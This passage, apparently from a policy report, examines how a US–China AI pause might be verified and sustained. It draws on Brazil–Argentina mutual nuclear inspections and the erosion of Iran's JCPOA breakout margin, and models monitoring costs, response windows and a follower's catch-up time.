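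Actual estimates show a similar imbalance. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, is about a third of China's total compute. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* estimates that the United States had 14.3 million AI chips at the end of that year and China had 4.6 million, a ratio of about three to one. If the ratio in computing power were the same, 660,000 H100-equivalents would be about a tenth of the American total. The true share would be smaller because American chips are better on average.

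Many smuggled chips may be running ordinary commercial services rather than a secret project. But they are missing from the sales records that an inspector would start with, and their owners have a reason not to come forward. An agreement would probably have to let China declare them without penalty, because otherwise it would begin with hundreds of thousands of uncounted chips.

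## Whether rivals can inspect each other: Brazil and Argentina

To declare all their chips and data centres, the United States and China would have to let each other's inspectors into places they would rather keep closed. Brazil and Argentina have let each other's inspectors into their nuclear plants since 1992. Before then, both had enrichment and reprocessing facilities outside international safeguards, neither belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and each worried that the other might want a bomb.

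### From a quarrel over dams to a treaty

In the 1970s both countries were mostly under military rule, and they were quarrelling over the Paraná river. Brazil was building the Itaipu dam with Paraguay, upstream of where Argentina planned its own, and Argentina feared losing water. Bandarra (2025), in *“A verification cotton” between crystals*, quotes a note from 1974 in which Brazil's president ruled out nuclear cooperation until they had settled such issues. Dunlap (2021), in *Rethinking Nuclear Cooperation in Argentina’s and Brazil’s Competition for Prestige, 1972–1980*, finds that their nuclear officials nonetheless made significant progress towards technical cooperation during those years.

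Brazil and Argentina settled their dispute over the dams in October 1979. The following May, their military presidents signed an accord on peaceful nuclear cooperation. Argentina would lend Brazil uranium and sell it tubing for reactor fuel, and Brazil would make part of a reactor vessel for Argentina. The accord gave neither country the right to inspect the other.

In 1982 Argentina fought Britain over the Falkland Islands and lost. Brazil stayed officially neutral but helped Argentina, for instance by making it harder for British warships to refuel. Bandarra argues that both armed forces then began to worry more about distant powers than about each other. Argentina returned to civilian rule in 1983 and Brazil in 1985.

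In November 1983, after telling Brazil's president, Argentina announced that it had learned to enrich uranium at a secret plant at Pilcaniyeu, in Patagonia. In 1985 Argentina's new president, Raúl Alfonsín, proposed that the two countries inspect each other. Brazil's president, José Sarney, had limited control over his armed forces and agreed only to a joint nuclear commission.

In 1986 a Brazilian newspaper reported that the air force had drilled shafts for nuclear explosions at Cachimbo, in the Amazon. According to Americas Quarterly (2015), Brazil told worried Argentine officials that the shafts were for nuclear waste. Bandarra describes Cachimbo as an intended nuclear test site.

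Sarney nevertheless visited Pilcaniyeu in July 1987. That September he announced that Brazil could also enrich uranium, again after warning the other government. Alfonsín visited the Brazilian navy's enrichment plant at Iperó in April 1988, and Sarney visited Argentina's reprocessing laboratory at Ezeiza in November. The visits showed each government where the other did its most sensitive work and let their experts meet there, although a presidential tour could not measure how much uranium a plant held.

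The next two presidents, Fernando Collor of Brazil and Carlos Menem of Argentina, turned the visits into a formal inspection system. In September 1990 Collor went to Cachimbo and symbolically closed the test site by throwing a spadeful of lime on it. In July 1991 he and Menem signed an agreement in Guadalajara, Mexico, in which both countries gave up nuclear explosives, including supposedly peaceful ones. It also created the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC). That December the two countries and ABACC signed a four-party agreement with the IAEA. It took effect in March 1994 and put all nuclear material in both countries under IAEA safeguards. Argentina joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1995 and Brazil in 1998.

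### How ABACC works

The negotiators first planned for each country's nuclear commission to inspect the other directly. They realised that any discrepancy would then become an accusation by one government against the other, whereas a joint agency could question either country about discrepancies itself.

ABACC runs a common accounting system. Plant operators record the nuclear material that arrives, leaves and stays, and national authorities report the figures to ABACC. ABACC's inspectors compare the records with their own measurements. The IAEA receives the reports through ABACC and inspects jointly with ABACC, but draws its own conclusions.

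A commission with two members from each country governs the agency. The agency has 12 professional staff, six from each country, and 11 support staff, according to ABACC's *Annual Report 2024* (2025). Most inspectors work in their own country's nuclear industry, and ABACC calls them in for particular missions. They know what the kind of plant they are inspecting should look like, and they have a national interest in noticing anything wrong.

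| 2024 | Argentina | Brazil |
|---|---|---|
| Facilities under ABACC safeguards | 50 | 25 |
| Enrichment facilities | 2 | 3 |
| Inspections | 52 | 60 |
| Unannounced inspections, included above | 2 | 15 |
| Visits to check plant design | 39 | 22 |
| Days of inspectors' work | 156 | 387 |
| Inspectors available from this country | 47 | 53 |

Brazil has a third of the facilities but took up about 70 per cent of the inspectors' time. This was partly because Argentine inspectors were at one Brazilian power station almost continuously from April to September, while the operator moved spent fuel into dry storage. The same rules apply to both countries, but the one with more sensitive activity gets more inspection.

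ABACC reports that in 2025 it had 98 inspectors and carried out 119 inspections at 75 facilities, which held 4,780 significant quantities of nuclear material. Much of that material is in spent fuel, so the figure doesn't mean that either country could quickly build thousands of weapons.

The IAEA's part in the system matters because two countries that inspect only each other could agree to overlook violations. In the 1980s some American and European observers feared that Brazil and Argentina might build a bomb together. Bandarra reports that the IAEA took about three years to accept that ABACC could carry out serious technical checks.

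### The centrifuges at Resende

In 2004, as Brazil prepared to open an industrial enrichment plant at Resende, it put panels around the centrifuges so that IAEA inspectors could not see them. Brazil said it was protecting its own technology from industrial espionage. Some outside critics suspected it of hiding how much of the design had come from abroad.

The two sides reached a compromise later that year. Brazil kept the centrifuges covered but let inspectors see more of the surrounding pipes and valves. Inspectors could measure the uranium going in and coming out, and check that nobody had added a connection through which material could escape. They could confirm that the plant was making reactor fuel without knowing how each centrifuge worked.

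This compromise is useful for AI because it shows that an inspected party can keep an important secret without making inspection worthless. It worked at Resende because uranium is simple to account for and all of it has to pass through pipes. A data centre's inputs and outputs reveal much less. Electricity use shows roughly how hard the chips are working, but not whether they are serving customers or training a forbidden model. An inspector would therefore need some trustworthy record of the computation itself.

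### The Additional Protocol

Costa's study of their nuclear diplomacy from 1995 to 2008 finds that both countries also rejected the Additional Protocol, which would give IAEA inspectors wider access to undeclared places. Neither had one in force at the end of 2024. Brazilian governments have argued that countries without nuclear weapons should not accept further duties while the nuclear powers keep their arsenals. They also want to protect the navy's work. Argentina has had fewer objections, but adopting the protocol alone would have separated it from Brazil.

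In 2011 the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members control most nuclear exports, agreed to accept a regional system like ABACC as a temporary substitute for the Additional Protocol when members sell enrichment or reprocessing technology. This rewarded Brazil and Argentina for inspecting each other, but it did not give inspectors the protocol's powers. ABACC is therefore stronger evidence that rivals can monitor declared plants than that they can find hidden ones.

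### Fuel for a nuclear submarine

Brazil's planned nuclear-powered submarine is harder to inspect than Resende because its fuel would spend long periods at sea, inside a reactor whose design is a military secret. The four-party agreement allows submarine propulsion but requires "special procedures" for the nuclear material while it is in use.

Brazil proposed such procedures in 2022, in the first stage of consultations it described in a paper to the United Nations. IAEA officials visited the sites that autumn and responded with an outline of their own. According to an IAEA report (2024), the agency adapted its proposal to protect sensitive information while giving assurance that no material would be diverted.

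They were still negotiating in November 2025. Japan's representative in Vienna noted that the technical talks had accelerated and that inspectors were regularly checking the design of the facilities (Shimizu 2025, *Statement by Minister SHIMIZU Chitaru at the IAEA Board of Governors Meeting*). The Australian Embassy in Vienna's *Agenda item 5(e)* adds that any arrangement will go to the agency's board "for appropriate action".

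A newer dispute could complicate that step. Cho's *US Backs IAEA Authority To Negotiate South Korean Submarine Safeguards* reports that on 18 November 2026 China objected to the IAEA and South Korea settling similar rules between themselves. China wants the board and all member states to decide, while the United States says the agency already has authority to negotiate. If China's position prevailed, Brazil might also need wider political approval.

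Brazil still has time because its submarine is 13 years late. *Brazil Nuclear Submarine Delayed to 2038 as Funding Falls Short* (Petrov, 2026) reports that the navy says it needs another $194 million a year. But President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva has tied the project to Brazil's sovereignty and standing in the world. On a visit to the navy's nuclear centre, he said that a country of Brazil's size could not spend its life with its head bowed, according to the South Korean newspaper Kyunghyang Shinmun.

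The United States and China would probably both ask for special procedures for military data centres. A submarine reactor holds a limited amount of fuel, which inspectors can measure before it goes in and after it comes out. But a country could train a forbidden model in an exempt data centre and copy it elsewhere before inspectors returned, so an agreement would have to limit the number of chips in exempt sites.

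### Whether inspection produced trust or followed it

Regular inspections began about 12 years after the 1980 accord, so they can't have started the rapprochement. The Wilson Center's *The Origins of Nuclear Cooperation*, which introduces an oral history by participants, says Sarney and Alfonsín took "a leap of faith". Stuenkel's *How Brazil and Argentina overcame their nuclear rivalry* (2015) also says that secret diplomacy and trust-building came before the agreement on safeguards.

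Cachimbo shows how incomplete that trust was. Brazil gave Argentina a misleading explanation of the shaft there, and the presidential visits did not expose it. Argentina continued to cooperate, but the risk was limited because Brazil could not use the shaft without a bomb, which it was still years away from having. Both countries had long breakout times, so each had time to correct a mistake about the other. A follower in an AI agreement would have much less time if its rival could break out in 3 months.

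Inspection probably did more to preserve trust than to create it. Alfonsín and Sarney were friends, but later presidents could not rely on that friendship. CARI, an Argentine foreign policy institute, describes strong ideological and personal differences between Lula and Argentina's current president, Javier Milei, though the two countries still cooperate in some practical areas. Inspections have continued, and ABACC hosted a meeting of the four parties in Rio de Janeiro on 3 November 2026.

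The two countries also had weaker motives to arm than most rivals. Physics Today's *ABACC to the future* calls them "rivals rather than mortal enemies". They had not fought each other since the nineteenth century, and by the late 1980s both governments cared more about inflation and trade. India and Pakistan, which were still fighting over Kashmir, signed an agreement on their nuclear facilities in 1988 but have never gone beyond exchanging lists of them. This suggests that motives mattered more than the design of the inspections, since India and Pakistan could have copied ABACC if they had wanted to.

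Rough equality seems to have helped as well. In 1977 the American congressman Paul Findley proposed mutual inspections, which Argentina's foreign ministry liked and Brazil dismissed. Brazil held back again in 1985, when Argentina had announced that it could enrich uranium and Brazil had not. Brazil opened its plant at Iperó only after announcing that it could enrich uranium too. Sarney's difficulties with the armed forces could also explain the delay, so the evidence is suggestive at best. But a government that is behind has an obvious reason to fear that inspections will expose its weakness or stop it from catching up.

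Outside pressure had mixed effects. Suppliers had restricted nuclear exports since India's 1974 test, and in 1990 West Germany, Brazil's main nuclear partner, announced it would require full safeguards. Inspection became more attractive because Brazil and Argentina wanted foreign technology and credit. Yet they had resisted American pressure for years, and their shared dislike of the Non-Proliferation Treaty brought them closer. ABACC let them reassure suppliers without signing a treaty they considered unfair. The United States and China have no comparable suppliers to satisfy, although each depends on some foreign goods.

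### Plan A's audits and its siting rule

Brazil and Argentina spent a decade building trust before they allowed regular inspection. AI Futures Project's Plan A, by contrast, is meant to work even if the United States and China each expect the other to cheat. Each country would send auditors to the other's licensed data centres to check that monitoring devices were in place and that nobody had tampered with them. Astral Codex Ten estimates that the monitoring technology would take one or two years to get ready.

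Finding enough inspectors need not be a serious obstacle. ABACC used 543 days of inspectors' work in 2024, or about seven for each facility. At the same rate, the world's roughly 500 data centres above 10 megawatts would need about 3,600 days, which is a year's work for 18 people. But unlike uranium in a sealed container, a data centre can change between visits, switching to a forbidden task in minutes. Inspectors would therefore have to rely mostly on monitoring devices, which nobody has yet used in this way between hostile governments.

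A violation would also have harsher consequences under Plan A than under ABACC. If Brazil or Argentina seriously broke the Guadalajara agreement, the other could suspend or end it and notify the United Nations and the Organization of American States. Under Plan A, a party that broke the deal could lose many of the chips it needed to benefit from doing so, because its newest computers would be within the other side's reach.

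How well this works depends on speed. In the earlier example, Party A could break out in 3 months and B's other responses take 4 months. Suppose three-quarters of A's chips are within B's reach. If a tenfold cut in compute makes research six times slower, as AI Futures Project estimates, losing three-quarters of the chips makes it about three times slower.

If B discovers the violation after 2 months and destroys the chips at once, A's last month of work would take about 3 months on the remaining chips. A would then finish in month 5, a month before B's other responses took effect. To stop A, B would have to destroy the chips within about seven weeks of the start. If monitoring devices revealed the violation after two weeks, B would have around five weeks to confirm it before acting.

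Those five weeks would be valuable, because false alarms could be disastrous. If the two countries had 40 monitored sites and each had a 1 per cent chance of a serious false alarm in a year, the chance of at least one would be 33 per cent. A joint agency like ABACC could investigate before either government had to accuse the other. But ABACC's commission has equal numbers of members from each country, so an agency with the same structure could deadlock over a decision.

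B might also prefer to capture the chips rather than destroy them. Plan A's system of regular permissions would make captured chips less useful. Without reliable locks, the siting rule meant to restrain A could shorten B's breakout time.

### When one party is far ahead

Brazil and Argentina had similar secrets to protect when they opened their plants, so each gave up roughly as much as the other by granting equal access. By the time of the dispute at Resende, Brazil had the more advanced enrichment industry, and it insisted on hiding its centrifuges. An AI leader would worry about revealing its technology from the start, because a follower's auditors could learn methods that would save them months of research, while its own auditors might learn little from the follower's data centres.

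The formula for a follower's catch-up time gives a rough idea of how much warning a leader could lose through inspections. A follower that is six months behind and at first gets half its progress from borrowed knowledge would need 8.3 months to catch up with a leader that had paused. If inspections doubled the rate at which the follower could borrow, it would need only 6.6 months. Inspections meant to protect the leader would therefore shorten its warning by almost two months.

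ABACC's way of choosing inspectors would make this worse. An engineer from DeepSeek would be well qualified to check one of Anthropic's data centres, just as an Argentine nuclear engineer is well qualified to check a Brazilian plant. But the DeepSeek engineer would also recognise which details could help DeepSeek. Auditors from other countries would have less reason to steal the leader's methods, though most countries with enough expertise depend on either the United States or China.

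Plan A reduces the problem by making research public, which would leave auditors less to steal. It would also raise both countries' permitted level of capability at the same rate, making them more equal, as Brazil and Argentina were when they began inspecting each other. According to Astral Codex Ten, an enforced tie is one reason China might accept, because it is currently behind. The tie would also require the United States to give up most of its lead before it knew whether the audits worked.

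A more gradual arrangement might be easier for the leader to accept. The two countries could begin by exchanging technical staff and visiting a few data centres, then add measurements that reveal little about methods, and inspect the most sensitive sites last. Brazil and Argentina followed a similar path, but it took them more than a decade. Neither could have won the race while they were still arranging the visits.

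## How long a breakout margin lasts

Brazil and Argentina could spend a decade arranging inspections because both were years from having a weapon when they began. Iran had a margin of about one year when the JCPOA took effect in January 2016. By May 2025, American intelligence thought Iran could probably make the material for a weapon in less than a week. Parties to an AI agreement would need to know both how large their margin is when they sign and how long it will last.

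### How Iran's year became a week

The limits worked for about three and a half years, and IAEA inspectors repeatedly confirmed that Iran was keeping them. President Trump nevertheless withdrew the United States from the deal on 8 May 2018 and restored American sanctions in two stages, after 90 and 180 days. Iran kept to the main limits for another year, while European governments tried with little success to preserve the promised trade.

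In July 2019 Iran exceeded the limits on its uranium stockpile and its enrichment level. It announced most of its steps in advance, and inspectors usually confirmed them within days. That November it resumed enrichment at Fordow, and in January 2020 it stopped accepting any cap on centrifuges. It began enriching to 20 per cent in January 2021 and to 60 per cent that April.

Uranium enriched to 60 per cent has already lost more than 99 per cent of the uranium-238 that a weapons programme would have to remove. In February 2023 Colin Kahl, a senior Pentagon official, told Congress that Iran could make one bomb's worth of material in about 12 days, compared with about 12 months when the United States left the nuclear deal. Two years later, the US Defense Intelligence Agency estimated that it would take less than a week.

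By then, the time needed for one weapon was no longer a good measure of the problem. The IAEA calculated that when Israel attacked in June 2025, Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, which contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. Iran had shortened its breakout time over six years, mostly in the open, rather than through the sudden dash that the one-year margin was meant to catch. American intelligence did not think it had decided to build a weapon.

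### From the strikes to late 2026

In August 2025, two months after the Israeli and American strikes, Britain, France and Germany triggered the JCPOA's "snapback". Under this procedure, UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them suspended, so Russia and China could not use their vetoes to stop them. The sanctions returned in late September. Iran then abandoned an arrangement it had just made with the IAEA for resuming inspections.

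The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026 and killed its Supreme Leader, Ali Khamenei. A ceasefire began on 8 April, but the United States started a naval blockade five days later. In June, the Associated Press's *US officials say Iran deal calls for diluting uranium at minimum* (2026) described a draft memorandum under which Iran would at least dilute its enriched uranium and the United States would waive sanctions without ending them permanently. No limits followed, and in November the Business Times's *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* reported that negotiations to constrain Iran's nuclear activities had "never got off the ground".

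On 9 September 2026 the IAEA's board voted by 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council. According to Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026), the council is unlikely to act, because Russia and China opposed the referral and both have vetoes. The board had found Iran in non-compliance almost 15 months earlier, on 12 June 2025, according to The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UNSC*.

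The IAEA reported on 13 November that it could not rule out that declared nuclear material in Iran had been diverted. It had been unable to verify the 440.9 kg of highly enriched uranium or another 8,599.6 kg enriched to lower levels. By weight of uranium, these stocks together are about 45 times what the JCPOA allowed. The Insider, a Russian news outlet, notes that the agency's rules call for monthly checks of uranium enriched to 60 per cent. The agency had not made one for 17 months. The finding does not mean that Iran has diverted anything. In June the agency's head, Rafael Grossi, described a "widespread impression" that the uranium was still near the uninspected plant at Isfahan, according to The Times of Israel.

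Both sides have since hardened their positions. On 12 November the Assembly of Experts, the clerical body that chooses Iran's Supreme Leader, urged the government to consider leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Bills to withdraw were before parliament by 23 November, according to the Russian magazine Profile. JNS's *IAEA chief says Iran hasn’t disclosed information on nuclear material* (2026) reports that American and Iranian forces were still exchanging strikes in the Gulf in mid-November. India TV's *Trump rules out deal with Iran* (2026) quotes President Trump as saying "we don't think we need an agreement any longer". Iran's foreign ministry said Iran would not discuss its nuclear programme until the war and the blockade ended.

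### Why the margin disappeared

The one-year margin lasted as long as both sides kept their promises, so its length was not what failed first. Some critics still blame the one-year standard, because they think a year was too short and that letting Iran enrich at all meant it could shorten the year whenever it chose. The standard was weaker against slow erosion. Governments knew how long they would have after a dash began, but Iran never dashed, and governments had not agreed on what to do about each smaller step. The Europeans opened a formal dispute in January 2020 but did not restore UN sanctions until more than six years after the first breach. Better detection would not have fixed this, because inspectors detected most violations within days.

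Expiry dates are a less direct cause. The cap on centrifuges was due to end in January 2026, and the limits on enrichment level and stockpile in January 2031. President Obama acknowledged in April 2015 that breakout time in the final years could shrink almost to zero. But before any of these limits ended, Iran's breakout time had already fallen to days. The shortest forecast discussed earlier for year 13 was about ten weeks, but the actual figure was below a week in year ten.

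The expiry dates still weakened the deal, because they gave opponents a reason to abandon it early. Trump called the expiry provisions unacceptable when he withdrew. He has since told Fox News that a new agreement must be permanent or the United States will strike again, according to the Greek site Enikos. A permanent agreement would not expire, but a later president could still leave it.

The American withdrawal best fits the timing of Iran's breaches. Iran broke no major limit until a year after it, and then broke several within months. The Jewish Press' *Debunking Iran's Most Recent Nuclear Inspection Stonewall* (2026), an editorial hostile to Iran, quotes Iran's foreign minister as saying that the withdrawal "dealt a profound blow to trust", but responds that Iran then built up uranium far beyond any civilian need. Both points are fair. Losing the promised sanctions relief explains why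 Iran stopped observing the limits, but not why it enriched uranium to 60 per cent. Iran took that step in the month that talks on restoring the deal began, so bargaining leverage is a plausible reason.

The lost year was hard to recover because Iran gained experience after 2019 in building and running advanced centrifuges, and no agreement could take that knowledge away. JINSA's estimate of 6.5 months for a revived JCPOA partly reflected those centrifuges. A new deal could still have provided a one-year margin, but it would have had to allow Iran fewer centrifuges or less uranium. Bombing cannot reliably remove the knowledge either, although Israel has killed some of Iran's leading nuclear scientists.

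The June 2025 strikes lengthened the time Iran would need to build a bomb but made another part of the timeline harder to see. JNS's *Iran still 9-12 months from acquiring nuclear weapon* (2026) relays a Reuters report that American intelligence put the time needed for a finished weapon, not just its material, at three to six months before the strikes and nine to 12 months afterwards. As of May, the 2026 war had not changed that estimate. Bulin's summary of the Reuters report for the Ukrainian site Babel adds that further delay would probably require removing or destroying the highly enriched uranium.

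A gain of about six months helps only if detection slows by less than that. Before the strikes, inspectors visited Iran's nuclear sites almost daily. Suppose they would have noticed a dash within a week. Most of the three to six months it required would then have been left for a response. If it now took eight months to discover a dash, only one to four of the nine to twelve months would remain. Intelligence agencies might detect one much sooner, but the IAEA can no longer check their conclusions.

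Iran's ambassador to the IAEA said in September that the strikes had made safe access to the bombed plants impossible, according to the Arms Control Association. Iran's nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, argues that the agency cannot demand inspections while refusing to condemn the strikes, according to The Times of Israel's *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes* (2026). Iran also fears that inspectors' findings could help its enemies choose targets, according to *War of Statements at IAEA Meeting* (2026), from the Iranian news agency ABNA. Iran, China and Russia demanded assurances that neither attacks nor threats would recur, in a joint statement reported in Al-Manar's *Iran, China, Russia Tie IAEA Verification to End of ‘Unprovoked Aggression’* (2026). The United States, Britain, France and Germany reply that no technical obstacle prevents inspectors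 from returning. Iran has an obvious motive to hide its uranium, but its fear has some basis, since the plants that inspectors visited most often were among those bombed.

The American withdrawal therefore explains the loss of the margin better than the other four causes. The expiry dates helped justify the withdrawal, and the lack of an agreed response to small violations let the margin keep shrinking. New knowledge made the margin harder to restore, and the strikes left everyone less sure how much time remained.

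### An AI margin that shrinks while everyone complies

As long as Iran kept to the JCPOA's limits, its enrichment capacity was nearly fixed, and so was its breakout time. In the AI pause that Gan models, the margin shrinks even if neither party cheats. The leader and follower stop improving their AI models but keep installing chips, so a follower that begins to cheat in the second year has much more compute than one that begins on the first day.

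Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months and that four times the compute only doubles research speed, so the speed of the follower's own research would double with each year of the pause. Its catch-up time falls more slowly because, at first, about 80 per cent of its progress comes from copying the leader's methods, and extra chips do not speed up copying.

| Months into the pause | Follower's catch-up time | Monitoring needed, in expected findings per month | Would both still accept it? |
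|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 0.032 | Yes |
| 6 | 10.3 months | 0.037 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 0.045 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 0.054 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 0.067 | No |

The visible gap between the two countries' models is the same in every row, so an observer who compared only the models would miss that the leader had lost more than half its time to respond.

### What deterrence and cost require

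The last column of the table depends on monitoring being good enough to make cheating unattractive and cheap enough that both governments would rather pay for it than race.

Let *C* be what a government gains if both pause, *S* what it gains from cheating successfully, and *R* what it gets if both race. Let *m* be the intensity of monitoring, measured as the expected number of findings per month if someone cheats, and *w* the response window in months. The chance that nobody discovers the cheating within the window is e^(−*mw*). A government caught in time ends up in a race. Cheating is therefore no better than complying if

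e^(−*mw*) × *S* + (1 − e^(−*mw*)) × *R* ≤ *C*.

Solving for *m* gives the least monitoring that deters:

*m* ≥ (1/*w*) × ln[(*S* − *R*)/(*C* − *R*)].

Halving the window doubles the monitoring needed. If each unit of monitoring costs a government *k*, it will join only if its gain from cooperation covers the bill:

*m* ≤ (*C* − *R*)/*k*.

Both conditions can hold only if the window is long enough:

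*w* ≥ *k* × ln[(*S* − *R*)/(*C* − *R*)]/(*C* − *R*).

In the example, *C* is 2.5, *S* is 3.2, *R* is 1.0 and *k* is 27. The logarithm is 0.383 and the gain from cooperation is 1.5, so the window must be at least 27 × 0.383/1.5 = 6.89 months. The follower's catch-up time falls to that minimum 18.9 months into the pause. After that, the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs more than cooperation is worth to either government.

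Gan stresses that these inputs are illustrative. Even the starting catch-up time of 12 months is the AI Futures Project's judgement, not a measurement. The direction of the result is more reliable than the date, because the time to respond will shrink if more chips speed up research and the pause lets chips accumulate. Meeting both conditions also doesn't guarantee an agreement, since racing remains a stable outcome if each side expects the other to race.

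The deterrent also fails if the leader would rather not carry out its threat to restart. In the main example, restarting after a violation is worth 1.0 to the leader and continuing to wait only 0.6. Those payoffs assume a 40 per cent chance of catastrophe if both countries race. When Gan simulates such a race using risk estimates from the AI Futures Project, the chance is 80 per cent. At that risk, the leader would prefer to wait even after discovering a violation, and the follower would know it. Gan finds that the threat becomes believable only after about six months of safety research during the pause. Cooperation can then be sustained from month 6.1 to month 10.4, just over four months.

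### Why more equal rivals have less time

In this model, giving the two sides equal resources to stabilize an agreement would shorten the leader's warning. A follower that is six months behind but has the leader's compute catches up in 4.4 months instead of 12, even if it copies nothing. Deterring it takes about 2.7 times (12/4.4) as much monitoring, which is too expensive for the agreement to start with the example's payoffs. If monitoring cost half as much, the minimum window would be 3.45 months and the agreement could start, but on the same formula it would last only about five months.

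The main example assumes a very weak follower. Its own research is only as fast as 1.7 per cent of the leader's compute would allow. CSIS's estimate, by contrast, gave China about a third as many AI chips as the United States. For a follower that borrows nothing from the leader, Gan calculates how far behind it must be for an agreement to start:

| Follower's compute compared with the leader's | Smallest lag at which an agreement could start |
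|---|---|
| Equal | 11.6 months |
| Half | 7.3 months |
| A quarter | 4.9 months |

A follower with a third of the compute and a lag of eight months, which was CAISI's estimate for China, would pass this test. The same formula gives it a catch-up time of about 8.6 months at the start, and the agreement would stop being supportable in less than five months. The lag of today's models may not carry over to more advanced ones, and the payoffs are still invented, so this does not predict how long a real treaty would last. But it suggests that 18.9 months is a generous figure for rivals as close as the United States and China.

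The model treats the follower's own protection in less detail. Gan derives the follower's catch-up time but assumes that a cheating leader would need 12 months to gain a decisive advantage. If that period also shrinks as compute grows, the leader's window runs out first and cooperation ends at month 12.4. The example used throughout these comparisons is less favourable still. Party A could break out in 3 months, and B needs 4 months to respond after discovering it, so B has no response window and no amount of monitoring would deter A. As under the simple timing test, B would need to respond faster or A would need to take longer to break out.

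Unequal prospects also bring the date forward. The main example assumes that each country would expect half the control over the future if they raced. If the leader expects 55 per cent and the follower 45, cooperation is less valuable to the follower and cheating is more tempting, so the date falls to month 10.8. With a 60 to 40 split, it falls to month 2.9. This happens because Gan assumes that a pause preserves the shares a race would produce. An agreement that offered the follower more than its share, such as access to the leader's systems, could give it a stronger reason to comply.

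### Making the margin last

Each row below changes only one term or assumption of the agreement in the main example, and the dates show how much the result depends on it.

| Change | Cooperation is supportable until |
|---|---|
| None | Month 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | Month 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| Response takes 1 month after discovery | Month 14.8 |
| Response takes 2 months after discovery | Month 10.9 |
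| Compute doubles every 3 months | Month 10.9 |
| Follower matches the leader's safety research | Month 25.5 |

Matched safety research helps by making the pause less risky, and therefore more valuable to both sides. It does not lengthen the follower's catch-up time. The rows on response time show that preparation matters as much as inspection. If a response took 4 months, as in the earlier example, interpolating between the published figures gives an end date of only about month 4.

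A fixed deadline for detecting and answering violations will become too long. Suppose the parties require a response within one year of a violation, which is soon enough on the first day of the pause. If the follower starts cheating at month 12 and inspectors discover it ten months later, they are still within the deadline, but the follower overtook the leader more than a month earlier. The agreement should set a separate deadline for each stage of the pause. If the response takes 4 months, inspectors would have 8 months to discover a violation that begins at the start of the pause, 4.6 months for one that begins after one year, and 1.7 months for one that begins after two. Meeting this schedule would be harder than writing it, because inspectors would have to become more than four times as fast in two years.

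If limits on compute kept both sides from adding chips, the follower's catch-up time would stop falling. The JCPOA similarly capped the number of Iran's centrifuges and restricted more advanced ones. A freeze would be expensive, however, because companies need new chips to serve customers, and the follower might object that it locked in the leader's advantage. An equal ceiling would answer that objection but make the follower's catch-up time much shorter. Limiting the growth of compute, with both sides keeping roughly their present shares, would make catch-up time fall more slowly at a lower commercial cost than a freeze.

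Secrecy about methods could delay the follower's catching up more than restricting its hardware would. In Gan's simulations, halving the rate at which the follower copies the leader raises its starting catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9, while halving the growth of its research capacity raises it only to 13.3. The comparison leaves out the drawbacks of both policies. Secrecy, for example, would conflict with Plan A's policy of publishing research.

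Short terms also protect the leader. If a pause is due to end before the follower could catch up, the leader will restart in time even if it never discovers the cheating. A first term of 11 months would meet that condition in the main example, but a second would have to be shorter than about nine months, because compute would have grown. Each renewal would also need a thorough audit, because a follower that had cheated undetected through the first term could otherwise carry its progress into the second. Short terms protect the follower less, because it would restart from behind whenever the leader cheated.

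### Ending or leaving the agreement

*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* recommends a much longer first term of five years. During that time, a new organisation would propose conditions for safely relaxing the limits. If governments could not agree on them, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. The long term gives researchers time to learn what safety requires. But it is more than three times the 18.9 months in Gan's example, so the agreement would need reviews and stricter monitoring long before the first decision on renewal.

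With a fixed end date, companies also know when to prepare for a race. At Gan's assumed rate of growth, each side would have 64 times as much compute after a three-year pause and about 1,000 times as much after five. Lifting every limit at once could then start a much faster race than the one the pause had stopped. The same paper on exit terms envisages raising the permitted training size in gradual steps. Each step could depend on a safety condition as well as a date.

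Withdrawal needs separate rules. The JCPOA required no notice before leaving, and the 90- and 180-day delays after the US withdrawal in 2018 were mainly to let businesses wind down their contracts. Iran stated in the deal that it would treat renewed sanctions as grounds to stop performing its commitments "in whole or in part", but the deal didn't specify how far Iran could go before the other parties would respond. An AI agreement could state which limits remain in force after one party leaves, and for how long.

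In the earlier example, the recommended four months' notice would give B just enough time to be ready on the day A was free to begin, but only if A keeps its chips under inspection until the notice expires. The paper on exit terms recommends a right of withdrawal mainly in case a country outside the agreement gets close to the frontier. It would omit the clause if no such country existed, citing the relative success of the Washington Naval Treaty. That treaty had a minimum term of about 14 years and then required two years' notice. Japan gave notice in 1934 and the limits ended in 1936, so a long notice period can delay a determined government's departure but can't prevent it.

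The JCPOA's schedule also shows the danger of letting penalties expire before the limits they enforce. The automatic return of UN sanctions could be triggered only until 18 October 2025, but the limits on Iran's enrichment level and stockpile were supposed to last until 2031. The Europeans had to use the procedure within weeks or lose it, even though Iran and the IAEA were trying to restart inspections at the time. An AI agreement could avoid that choice by keeping its penalties available as long as any limit remained in force, and long enough afterwards to deal with violations discovered late.
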